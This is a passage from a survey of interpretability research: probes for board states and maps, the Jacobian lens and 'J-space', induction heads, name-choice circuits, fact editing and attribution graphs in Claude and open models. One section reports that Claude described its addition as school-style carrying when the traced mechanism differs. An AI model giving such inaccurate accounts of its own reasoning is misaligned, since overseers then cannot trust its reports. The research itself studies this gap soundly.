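The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then checked whether the model's predicted moves fit the altered board. The predictions did fit, with an average of 0.12 wrong or missing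 moves per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. They fit even when the altered board was one that no legal game can reach.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Let m be 1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let p be 1 when Black moves next and −1 when White does. A disc is black when m × p is 1 and white when it is −1.

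A linear probe using only m and p would compute am + bp + d, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Its outputs for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), sum to 2d, so d must be positive. Its outputs for the two white cases also sum to 2d, so d must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a probe for "mine" and "yours" avoids this conflict. These probes were more than 99% accurate, and adding their directions changed the model's moves about as well as the earlier, more complicated procedure. A linear probe may therefore fail because of the labels the researcher chose.

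Later work raised doubts about how general this "world model" is. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found neurons that apply narrow rules, such as updating a few squares when a particular move occurs next to a particular pattern. The model seems to compute the board state from many such rules, without a general procedure for flipping a line of discs.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models treat different sequences that lead to the same state as equivalent. An Othello model trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did not. A model trained on taxi rides in New York nearly always gave valid directions, yet the street map implied by its routes contained impossible streets, and it often failed when it had to take a detour.

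In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave Othello models a little extra training to output the board. The predicted boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal next moves as the real ones. This fits the models' original training, which was only to predict moves.

The intervention test still shows that Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board and uses it to choose moves. The other findings show that a model can have such a record without a general understanding of the game that it can apply to other tasks.

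### Places on a map

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recorded activations from Llama 2 language models on tens of thousands of place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from them. For the largest model, the probes accounted for 91% of the variation in position among places around the world, but only 46% among places in New York City. Similar probes recovered the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

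A probe trained without any data from a particular country usually placed that country in the right direction from other countries but at the wrong position, so some of the map's precision came from the probe's training. The evidence also comes mostly from reading coordinates out of the model's activations rather than changing them, which makes it weaker than the Othello result as evidence that the model uses these coordinates.

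### Circles and curves

Some concepts don't fit on a straight line. If a model represented Monday to Sunday as the numbers 1 to 7, Sunday and Monday would be furthest apart, and the day after Sunday would be 8 instead of 1. On a circle, each day is a turn of about 51 degrees from the last, and Monday follows Sunday. The network that learned to add modulo 113 also used circles, because numbers modulo 113 wrap around in the same way.

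Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped related SAE latents and found that language models represent weekdays and months as circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. In the early layers, changing only the position on the circle affected its answers nearly as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a clear circle of weekdays but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have a suitable representation and still be unable to do the task.

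If the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis requires every concept to have one direction, circular representations refute it. In 2024, Olah proposed a looser definition, in which a representation is linear if features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. A circle can meet this definition because it lies in a plane, and the model can add a point in that plane to whatever else it represents.

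In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that several models represent whole numbers on a more complicated shape, a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for repeating properties such as the last digit.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model tracks the number of characters in the current line, which it represents as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Nearby counts have similar directions and distant counts have different ones. The curve is a compromise between two alternatives. If the counts were placed along a straight line from zero, 40 and 41 would have the same direction and differ in strength by only 2.5%. Giving every count its own dimension would keep them distinct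 but require well over a hundred dimensions. Attention heads rotate the curve so that the count aligns with the line's width when the end of the line is near.

An SAE divides this curve into pieces, with each latent active for a range of counts. Someone who read the latents one by one would find a sensible label for each and could easily miss that they form a single curve.

### Reading words the model hasn't produced

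A model's activations may contain concepts that appear in neither its input nor its output. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, was an early way to look for them. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the weights that normally convert the final layer into scores for words. This works only if the middle layer stores concepts along the same directions as the final layer.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, added a correction for changes between layers. A Jacobian is a grid of numbers that gives the rate at which each output changes as each input changes. The researchers calculated how small changes at a middle layer affect the final residual stream, both for the current token and for later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 pieces of text. With J as this average, the Jacobian lens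 (J-lens) is:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the residual stream at the middle layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling before output, W contains the output weights, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the output weights are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "web". A middle layer holds h = (0, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0 and "web" a score of 1. Now suppose later layers typically move most of the second number into the first position, so that J h is (0.8, 0.2). The J-lens then ranks "spider" first, with a score of 0.8 against 0.2 for "web".

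Averaging over many texts is important because an activation may affect a word in one context for reasons peculiar to that context. Averaging leaves the activation's general tendency to make the word more likely, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the lens gave "ERROR" for code containing an error that nobody had pointed out, and gave a protein's function when the model read only the raw letters of its sequence.

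The lens has a direction for every token in the vocabulary, but only about 25 are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all the activations that are sums of a few of these directions in positive amounts. The J-space is not a separate part of the network. In the middle layers, it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

### Experiments on the J-space

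To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers measured an activation's strength along two of them, exchanged the two values and left the rest alone. These are some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Task | Swap | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | Soccer and rugby | Soccer | Rugby |
| Number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider and ant | 8 | 6 |
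| Capital of France | France and China | Paris | Beijing |
| Famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish and French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the Spanish passage | Spanish and French | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

Swaps work less reliably on average than in these examples. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider question, they produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a test of whether one representation can serve many purposes, as with France's capital, language and continent, they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. Country names worked best and number words worst, perhaps because small numbers don't lie along the directions for their names, which would be unsurprising given the helix.

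The researchers built the lens from effects on output words, which could by itself explain why its directions change output words. To try to rule this out, they found representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part fixed.

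Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has, although the "spider" direction could already partly encode "8".

The contents of the J-space also depend on instructions. When the model was told to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned at all.

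The line-breaking task gives the clearest contrast between what is inside the J-space and what is outside it. When the model was continuing a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where the line ended. When the model was asked for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. So the model tracks the count in both cases, but uses the J-space only when it has to report the number or do something new with it.

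### What fails without it

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, across a range of layers. They spared directions for words the model was already likely to output, so that they wouldn't simply be preventing it from giving its answer. The effects varied sharply by task:

| Little change | Worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unstated intermediate step |
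| Judging sentiment | Summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia without answer choices |
| Picking the odd one out | Sonnets |

Heavy removal reduced accuracy to nearly zero on the questions with intermediate steps. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. The model's descriptions of its own supposed experience and of other people's experiences both became flat and mechanical, so this result concerns a way of writing and isn't specific to the model's reports about itself.

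The researchers describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the lost ones as flexible. This is plausible for line breaks and arithmetic, but they admit they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. Unless someone can, researchers risk calling a task automatic merely because it survived.

### Two outside assessments

The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain in which specialised systems work mostly in isolation and share selected information through a "global workspace". *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the work, notes that some headlines presented this as Anthropic having found consciousness. Anthropic commissioned commentaries from outside experts.

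In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda separates four claims. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens reads it better than the logit lens. He is partly persuaded that the lens is useful in practice. He takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting claim.

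Nanda considers a rival explanation for some of the swaps. A model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" to get "Paris", rather than finding "France" first and then "Paris". Changing the country would then change the capital without any intermediate step. The timing of the swaps in Claude is evidence against this, but on some prompts in an open model, he found that swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He finds other cases harder to explain away, such as one in which swapping a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light" also changed the word before it from "coming" to "morning".

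He expects the lens to miss some important concepts and show others that aren't there, so he recommends using it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour, which other methods must then confirm.

The other assessment came from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They see strong parallels with the theory in the J-space's limited capacity, its use by many parts of the network and its role in deliberate reasoning.

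Their questions about the comparison also led to new experiments. In people, a stimulus tends to enter the workspace completely or not at all. Anthropic's researchers tested for this by blending the input representations of two countries. The early layers reflected the blend roughly in proportion, but from about a third of the way through the network, activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

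Dehaene and Naccache also pointed out that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any layer. Many of the 25 are probably different words for aspects of one idea.

The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The J-space shares its neurons with everything else the model represents, while the theory predicts specialised workspace neurons in the brain. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. The two neuroscientists believe that consciousness is just this kind of information processing, so they give the parallels more weight than someone who rejects that view would.

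### Replications

Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over only 25 short texts. *J-Space* repeated the spider example on a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. There "spiders" was the J-lens's top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, before the logit lens showed anything relevant.

*JLence* (2026), one programmer's reproduction on four open models with up to 9 billion weights, confirmed five of six main findings, all but selectivity. In Gemma 2 9B, removing J-space directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%. Swapping Spanish for French also made the model continue the passage in French, which didn't happen with Claude. Swapping France for China also changed the model's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing.

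The 9-billion-weight test wasn't an exact replication, because it removed a fixed set of directions instead of the strongest ones at each token. But *JLence* also tried choosing directions for each input on smaller models and still found no selective loss of reasoning. It attributes the difference to model size, which may be right, since Claude models are probably much larger. But that makes the selective effect on reasoning less well established for language models in general than the finding that intermediate concepts are readable.

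The J-lens also does worse on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) found that the logit lens predicted the model's next word better than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Next-word prediction is a poor test of a tool for finding unspoken concepts, but the J-lens was also worse at predicting words further ahead. The author, a self-described beginner, notes that the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

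Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that they might have added a concept to its activations and asked it to name the concept, which it did in most trials. They adapted this "injected thoughts" test from earlier work on Claude, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports that the earlier result did not carry over to that large open model. The ability may therefore depend on a model's training as well as its size.

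### Newer versions of the lens

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens mostly produces gibberish. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether these layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) provides evidence that the lens fails to read them, at least in open models. The R-lens treats some quantities as constants when calculating backwards through the network, so that errors build up less.

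For the token "Jordan" in a prompt about Michael Jordan, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens showed it at layer 20. For "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The improvement tended to grow with model size, and the smallest models showed none. Removing the R-lens's directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens's in nearly all the models, which suggests that the R-lens not only gives clearer lists but also better identifies directions the models use. If the same is true of Claude, the J-space may begin at an earlier layer than the original experiments suggested.

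In October 2026, Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate average for each and combines the averages using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor results. It also includes the R-lens's changes and filters out spurious words. In its developers' tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor, though they describe the work as preliminary. Researchers can try J-lenses on many open models through Neuronpedia's public demonstration, *Jacobian Lens*.

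In all these versions, a concept without a single-token name, such as "prompt injection", appears in pieces or not at all, and the list leaves out how concepts relate to one another. For example, "dog", "man" and "bite" could all be at the top of the list whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog.

### Descriptions in full sentences

A sentence could express such relations, so researchers have also tried to turn activations into ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues describe three approaches. One copies an activation into a prompt that leads the model to describe it. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations. The third, a natural-language autoencoder, works like an SAE but uses text as the intermediate representation. One part describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone.

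The main danger is confabulation, meaning fluent details that have no basis in the activation. For autoencoders, researchers can measure the difference between the original activation and the reconstruction, but a small difference doesn't show that every statement in the description is true. Suppose an activation represents French cooking and the description mentions a chef in 1920s Paris. The reconstruction could be good because of "chef" and "Paris", even if the decade has no basis in the activation. A stricter test would delete one detail at a time and check whether the reconstruction gets worse.

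Researchers can test a model that answers questions about another model's activations by asking it questions with known answers, but it may be able to answer them without the activation. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that such systems could do well on common tests with no access to the other model's internals. Their descriptions often reflected information already stored in the describing model.

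*Activation Oracles* (2025) used a better test. Researchers first trained a secret into a model, then asked about it using activations from text that didn't mention it. Even this test establishes accuracy only for planted secrets. For other thoughts, researchers often have to compare one method with another, and Nanda cautions that the J-lens and natural-language autoencoders may agree partly because both depend on the structure of the model's vocabulary.

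## Which computations inside language models have been traced?

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a model gets from one concept in its activations to the next, and from the last concept to a word. A list of the concepts doesn't explain this. Researchers have traced a few simple behaviours closely and some harder ones in outline, but for most text nobody can yet say how a model arrives at its next word.

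### Repeating a sequence

The best-understood circuit in language models continues text that has occurred before. Suppose a story mentions the "Dursleys", which a model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and later the story gets as far as "D", "urs" again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers supply the ending:

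1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The first "leys" now carries the information that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", a head in a later layer gives most of its attention to a token that carries this information. That token is the first "leys", so the head raises the logit of "leys".

The second head is called an induction head. It follows a rule rather than a stored list of phrases, so it also works on random tokens that never occurred together in training. The rule can also make predictions worse. If "Mrs" has always been followed by "Dursley" so far, a model with induction heads gives "Potter" a lower probability the first time "Mrs Potter" appears.

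Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same short period.

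One-layer models developed neither, as expected, since the second step needs the result of the first. The researchers then changed the attention formula so that a head could match a token by the one before it, which let a single layer perform both steps. With that change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner.

The evidence is strongest for small models. In those without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there is mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. Another ability could have developed at that time and caused both changes. For example, the models may have been learning to combine the results of several layers, which would help with many things besides induction.

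*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the removal test to somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good causal evidence, though predicting artificial sequences may depend on induction more than predicting ordinary text does.

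In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) partly explain why training produces these heads. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and found that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

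### Choosing between two names

Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit in GPT-2 Small, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced for the task of choosing between two names. In sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit is higher by 3.56 on average, and a lead of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

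One way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that do roughly this:

| Group | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that information to signal that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before |
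| Duplicate token heads | Send the same signal by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers are missing |

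The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's activation with its activation on a sentence about three unrelated names, but let the change affect only one later part of the model. If the lead for "Mary" dropped, that connection mattered. They then tested what each head does. In more than 95% of trials, a name fed to the name movers was among the five tokens those heads promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

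The induction heads in this circuit mostly signal a position instead of supplying the next word, so a head that does one thing in one task may do something else in another. Removing all the name movers at once reduced the lead by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

With every head outside the circuit neutralised, the lead was within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance. A high score doesn't show that a circuit includes every head that matters, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, even though those heads affect the output. The full circuit matched the whole model more closely than the smaller one did when the researchers removed heads at random or by group. But by searching deliberately, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the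 circuit's lead and the model's.

The score also depends on how researchers remove a component. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences with three different names. Suppose a head adds 2 to the lead when a name occurs twice and 0 otherwise. Its average over the three-name sentences is 0, so removing it lowers the lead by 2. Its average over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, is 2, so removing it would appear to have no effect. Setting activations to zero gave noisy results. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined several published circuits and found that seemingly minor changes in the removal method could alter the scores considerably.

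The 87% also excludes the MLP blocks, which the researchers left intact. The model can't do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed, so those blocks do something necessary that the circuit doesn't describe.

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second "Mary" should lead it to make more mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

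### Recalling and editing a fact

A model can complete the sentence about Mary and John with a name already in it, but to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it needs a fact it learned in training. Researchers have therefore tried to find where models store such facts.

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They added enough random noise to the tokens for the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", that the model no longer gave the correct answer. Then they restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones made the model answer correctly again. The MLP blocks in the middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject, so the researchers proposed that these blocks retrieve facts about the subject.

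They backed this up by editing the weights there. They treated an MLP block's output weights W as a lookup table, in which a list of neuron activations k stands for the subject and Wk is what the block retrieves. To make the block retrieve a new value v, one can use

W(new) = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W(new) by k gives exactly v, while any activations perpendicular to k give the same result as before. (The published method also takes into account the activations the block usually receives.) With v chosen to produce "Rome", the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question is reworded.

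Hase and co-authors argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that successfully editing a fact at one spot doesn't establish that the fact was stored there. An edit elsewhere might have worked as well or better, even where tracing finds a weaker effect. When they compared tracing and editing fact by fact, the tracing result was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. They could change a fact by editing layers far from where tracing had found it.

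This can happen because tracing finds activations that carry the old answer, while an edit works at any layer where it can make a new answer outweigh the old one. If layer 17 adds 3 to the logit for "Paris", an edit to layer 6 that adds 5 to the logit for "Rome" will change the output even though layer 17 still adds its 3. Tracing may still correctly identify where the model retrieves the fact, but a successful edit is poor evidence that it does.

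### A replacement model that people can read

The circuits for names and facts consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, each of which does many unrelated jobs on other text. Researchers also had to choose the task in advance. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use smaller parts and start from a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method:

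1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the model's MLP blocks. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and record which latents are active.
3. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP block. The error node supplies the missing amount.
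4. Keep the attention shares from the original run fixed.
5. Calculate how much each active latent contributes to each later one, and discard the contributions that matter least.

With attention fixed, a contribution is simple to calculate:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a latent that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from latents for Texas, 0.9 from latents for capitals, −0.4 from other latents and 0.3 from error nodes, for a total input of 2.0. Researchers can trace the first three amounts further back, but not the 0.3, because they have no explanation for where an error node's value comes from.

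Without error nodes, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using a transcoder with 10 million latents. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, so the figure would presumably be higher where the next word is easier to predict. The figure does not apply to Claude. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained a transcoder with 30 million latents, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

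Error nodes make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly on the prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing latents in the original model. In the 18-layer model, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse many layers later.

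### Two-step facts and planned rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Claude could have memorised this answer, or first worked out that the state is Texas.

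In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. The Texas latents, together with a group that promotes the names of capitals, raise the logit of "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas latents and activated ones for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because changing the state changed the answer to the new state's capital. The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

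These graphs often contain parallel routes, which could explain why a fact may have no single location. When the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route runs from his name and promotes basketball, while another runs from the word "sport" and promotes sports in general. Suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other route.

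Some parts of a circuit work across languages. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the latents they had labelled as multilingual were active on all three prompts. When they used latents from English prompts to replace "opposite" with "synonym", or "small" with "hot", Claude gave a suitable answer in the language of the question. But the swap to synonyms needed six times the normal activation, so it is weaker evidence of how the circuit ordinarily works.

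Rhyme was a harder case because the rhyming word comes several tokens later. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changes at other tokens had no such effect. The "rabbit" latents also contributed to the choice of "like", which helped make a line that could end in "rabbit".

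To test how general this was, the researchers activated latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems. Claude ended the next line with that word 70% of the time, so these latents can control a rhyme. The evidence that Claude ordinarily uses them comes from suppressing latents that were already active. The researchers found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a latent for the word.

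### 36 + 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main routes. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The second route depends on latents that work like entries in an addition table. One is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs an intermediate step like this. A latent adds up one amount for the first number and one for the second, and it is active only if the total is high enough. Suppose a latent for "the sum is 5" were active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3:

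total(1 + 4) + total(2 + 3) = total(1 + 3) + total(2 + 4)

The two sides are equal because they contain the same four amounts. If both totals on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the latent would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. This means no latent can detect a sum directly from the two numbers.

The researchers tested the two routes by suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6. The answer became 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit, as expected if the approximate route still worked. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91.

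The latent for 6 and 9 is also active in text with no visible sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model has to predict the year. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9 and the volume number ends in 6, so the year of publication, which is their sum, ends in 5. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model evidently reuses one piece of arithmetic in very different settings, which testing it only on sums would not have revealed.

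When asked how it had got 95, Claude's answer was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph shows nothing like this method, which is the one taught in school. The researchers also traced the sum in that conversation and found the same latents as before. They explain the mismatch by proposing that a model learns to add by getting sums right, but learns to describe addition by imitating people's explanations. The graph is incomplete, so carrying could still happen in a part it doesn't show. However, the suppression experiments support the traced method, and there is no comparable evidence for Claude's account.

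### What attribution graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures come from keeping attention fixed. For example, an induction head could supply "Sally" as the next word of "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows only that the model answers "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. It doesn't show how the model found the right token, which earlier work on induction heads had explained. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question traced Claude's answer, "B", to a latent for tokens that follow "(B)", but didn't show how the model knew that this option was correct. Further investigation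 found three latents that seem to be active on the correct option, and changing them showed that they play a crucial role.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. These studies appear in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which also includes a toy model of how a transcoder can imitate a network's outputs by a different mechanism.

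People also have to do much of the interpreting. A graph can contain hundreds of latents and tens of thousands of connections even after pruning, and researchers group similar latents by hand. Ameisen and colleagues checked twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, so a box labelled "say 'during'" in a diagram would stand for different latents on different prompts.

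### Circuits made of neurons

A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train and never copies the MLP block perfectly. Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, asked whether they could trace circuits through a model's own neurons instead. Earlier attempts had found neuron circuits much larger than circuits of SAE latents. The researchers found that this was partly because people had measured the MLP block's output, after the neurons' contributions had been added together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence removed most of the remaining difference in size.

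The researchers mainly tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. The connections were harder to reduce. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to keep just over 80% of the preference.

They also repeated the Dallas example in the version of Llama trained for conversation. Their method picked out 257 influential neurons, and they selected 23 of these that had clear descriptions. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Claude, including Texas and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

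Two different models, studied by different methods, have similar circuits, which is the best evidence that the two-step route is more than an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder. The researchers selected the 23 neurons already knowing which groups to look for, so this evidence is weaker than if an automatic rule had selected them. Arora and colleagues concede that the full circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

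Llama also has a small circuit for arithmetic. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Feucht and others, who found 28 neurons in one layer that perform addition in base 10. The model uses them for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups that respond at regular intervals, which fits the evidence that models represent numbers partly on circles.

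None of these open models is close to the frontier in late 2026. Among commercial models, the most detailed published circuits still appear to be those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it counts characters to decide where to break a line. Researchers have swapped intermediate concepts in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that the model uses those concepts, but not which components compute them.

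### Shared tests for circuit methods

Methods are hard to compare when each group picks its own task and its own way of removing components. The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes the models, the tasks and the altered inputs used for patching. One part tests how well a method finds the components behind a behaviour, and the other tests how well it finds a particular variable, such as an intermediate result.

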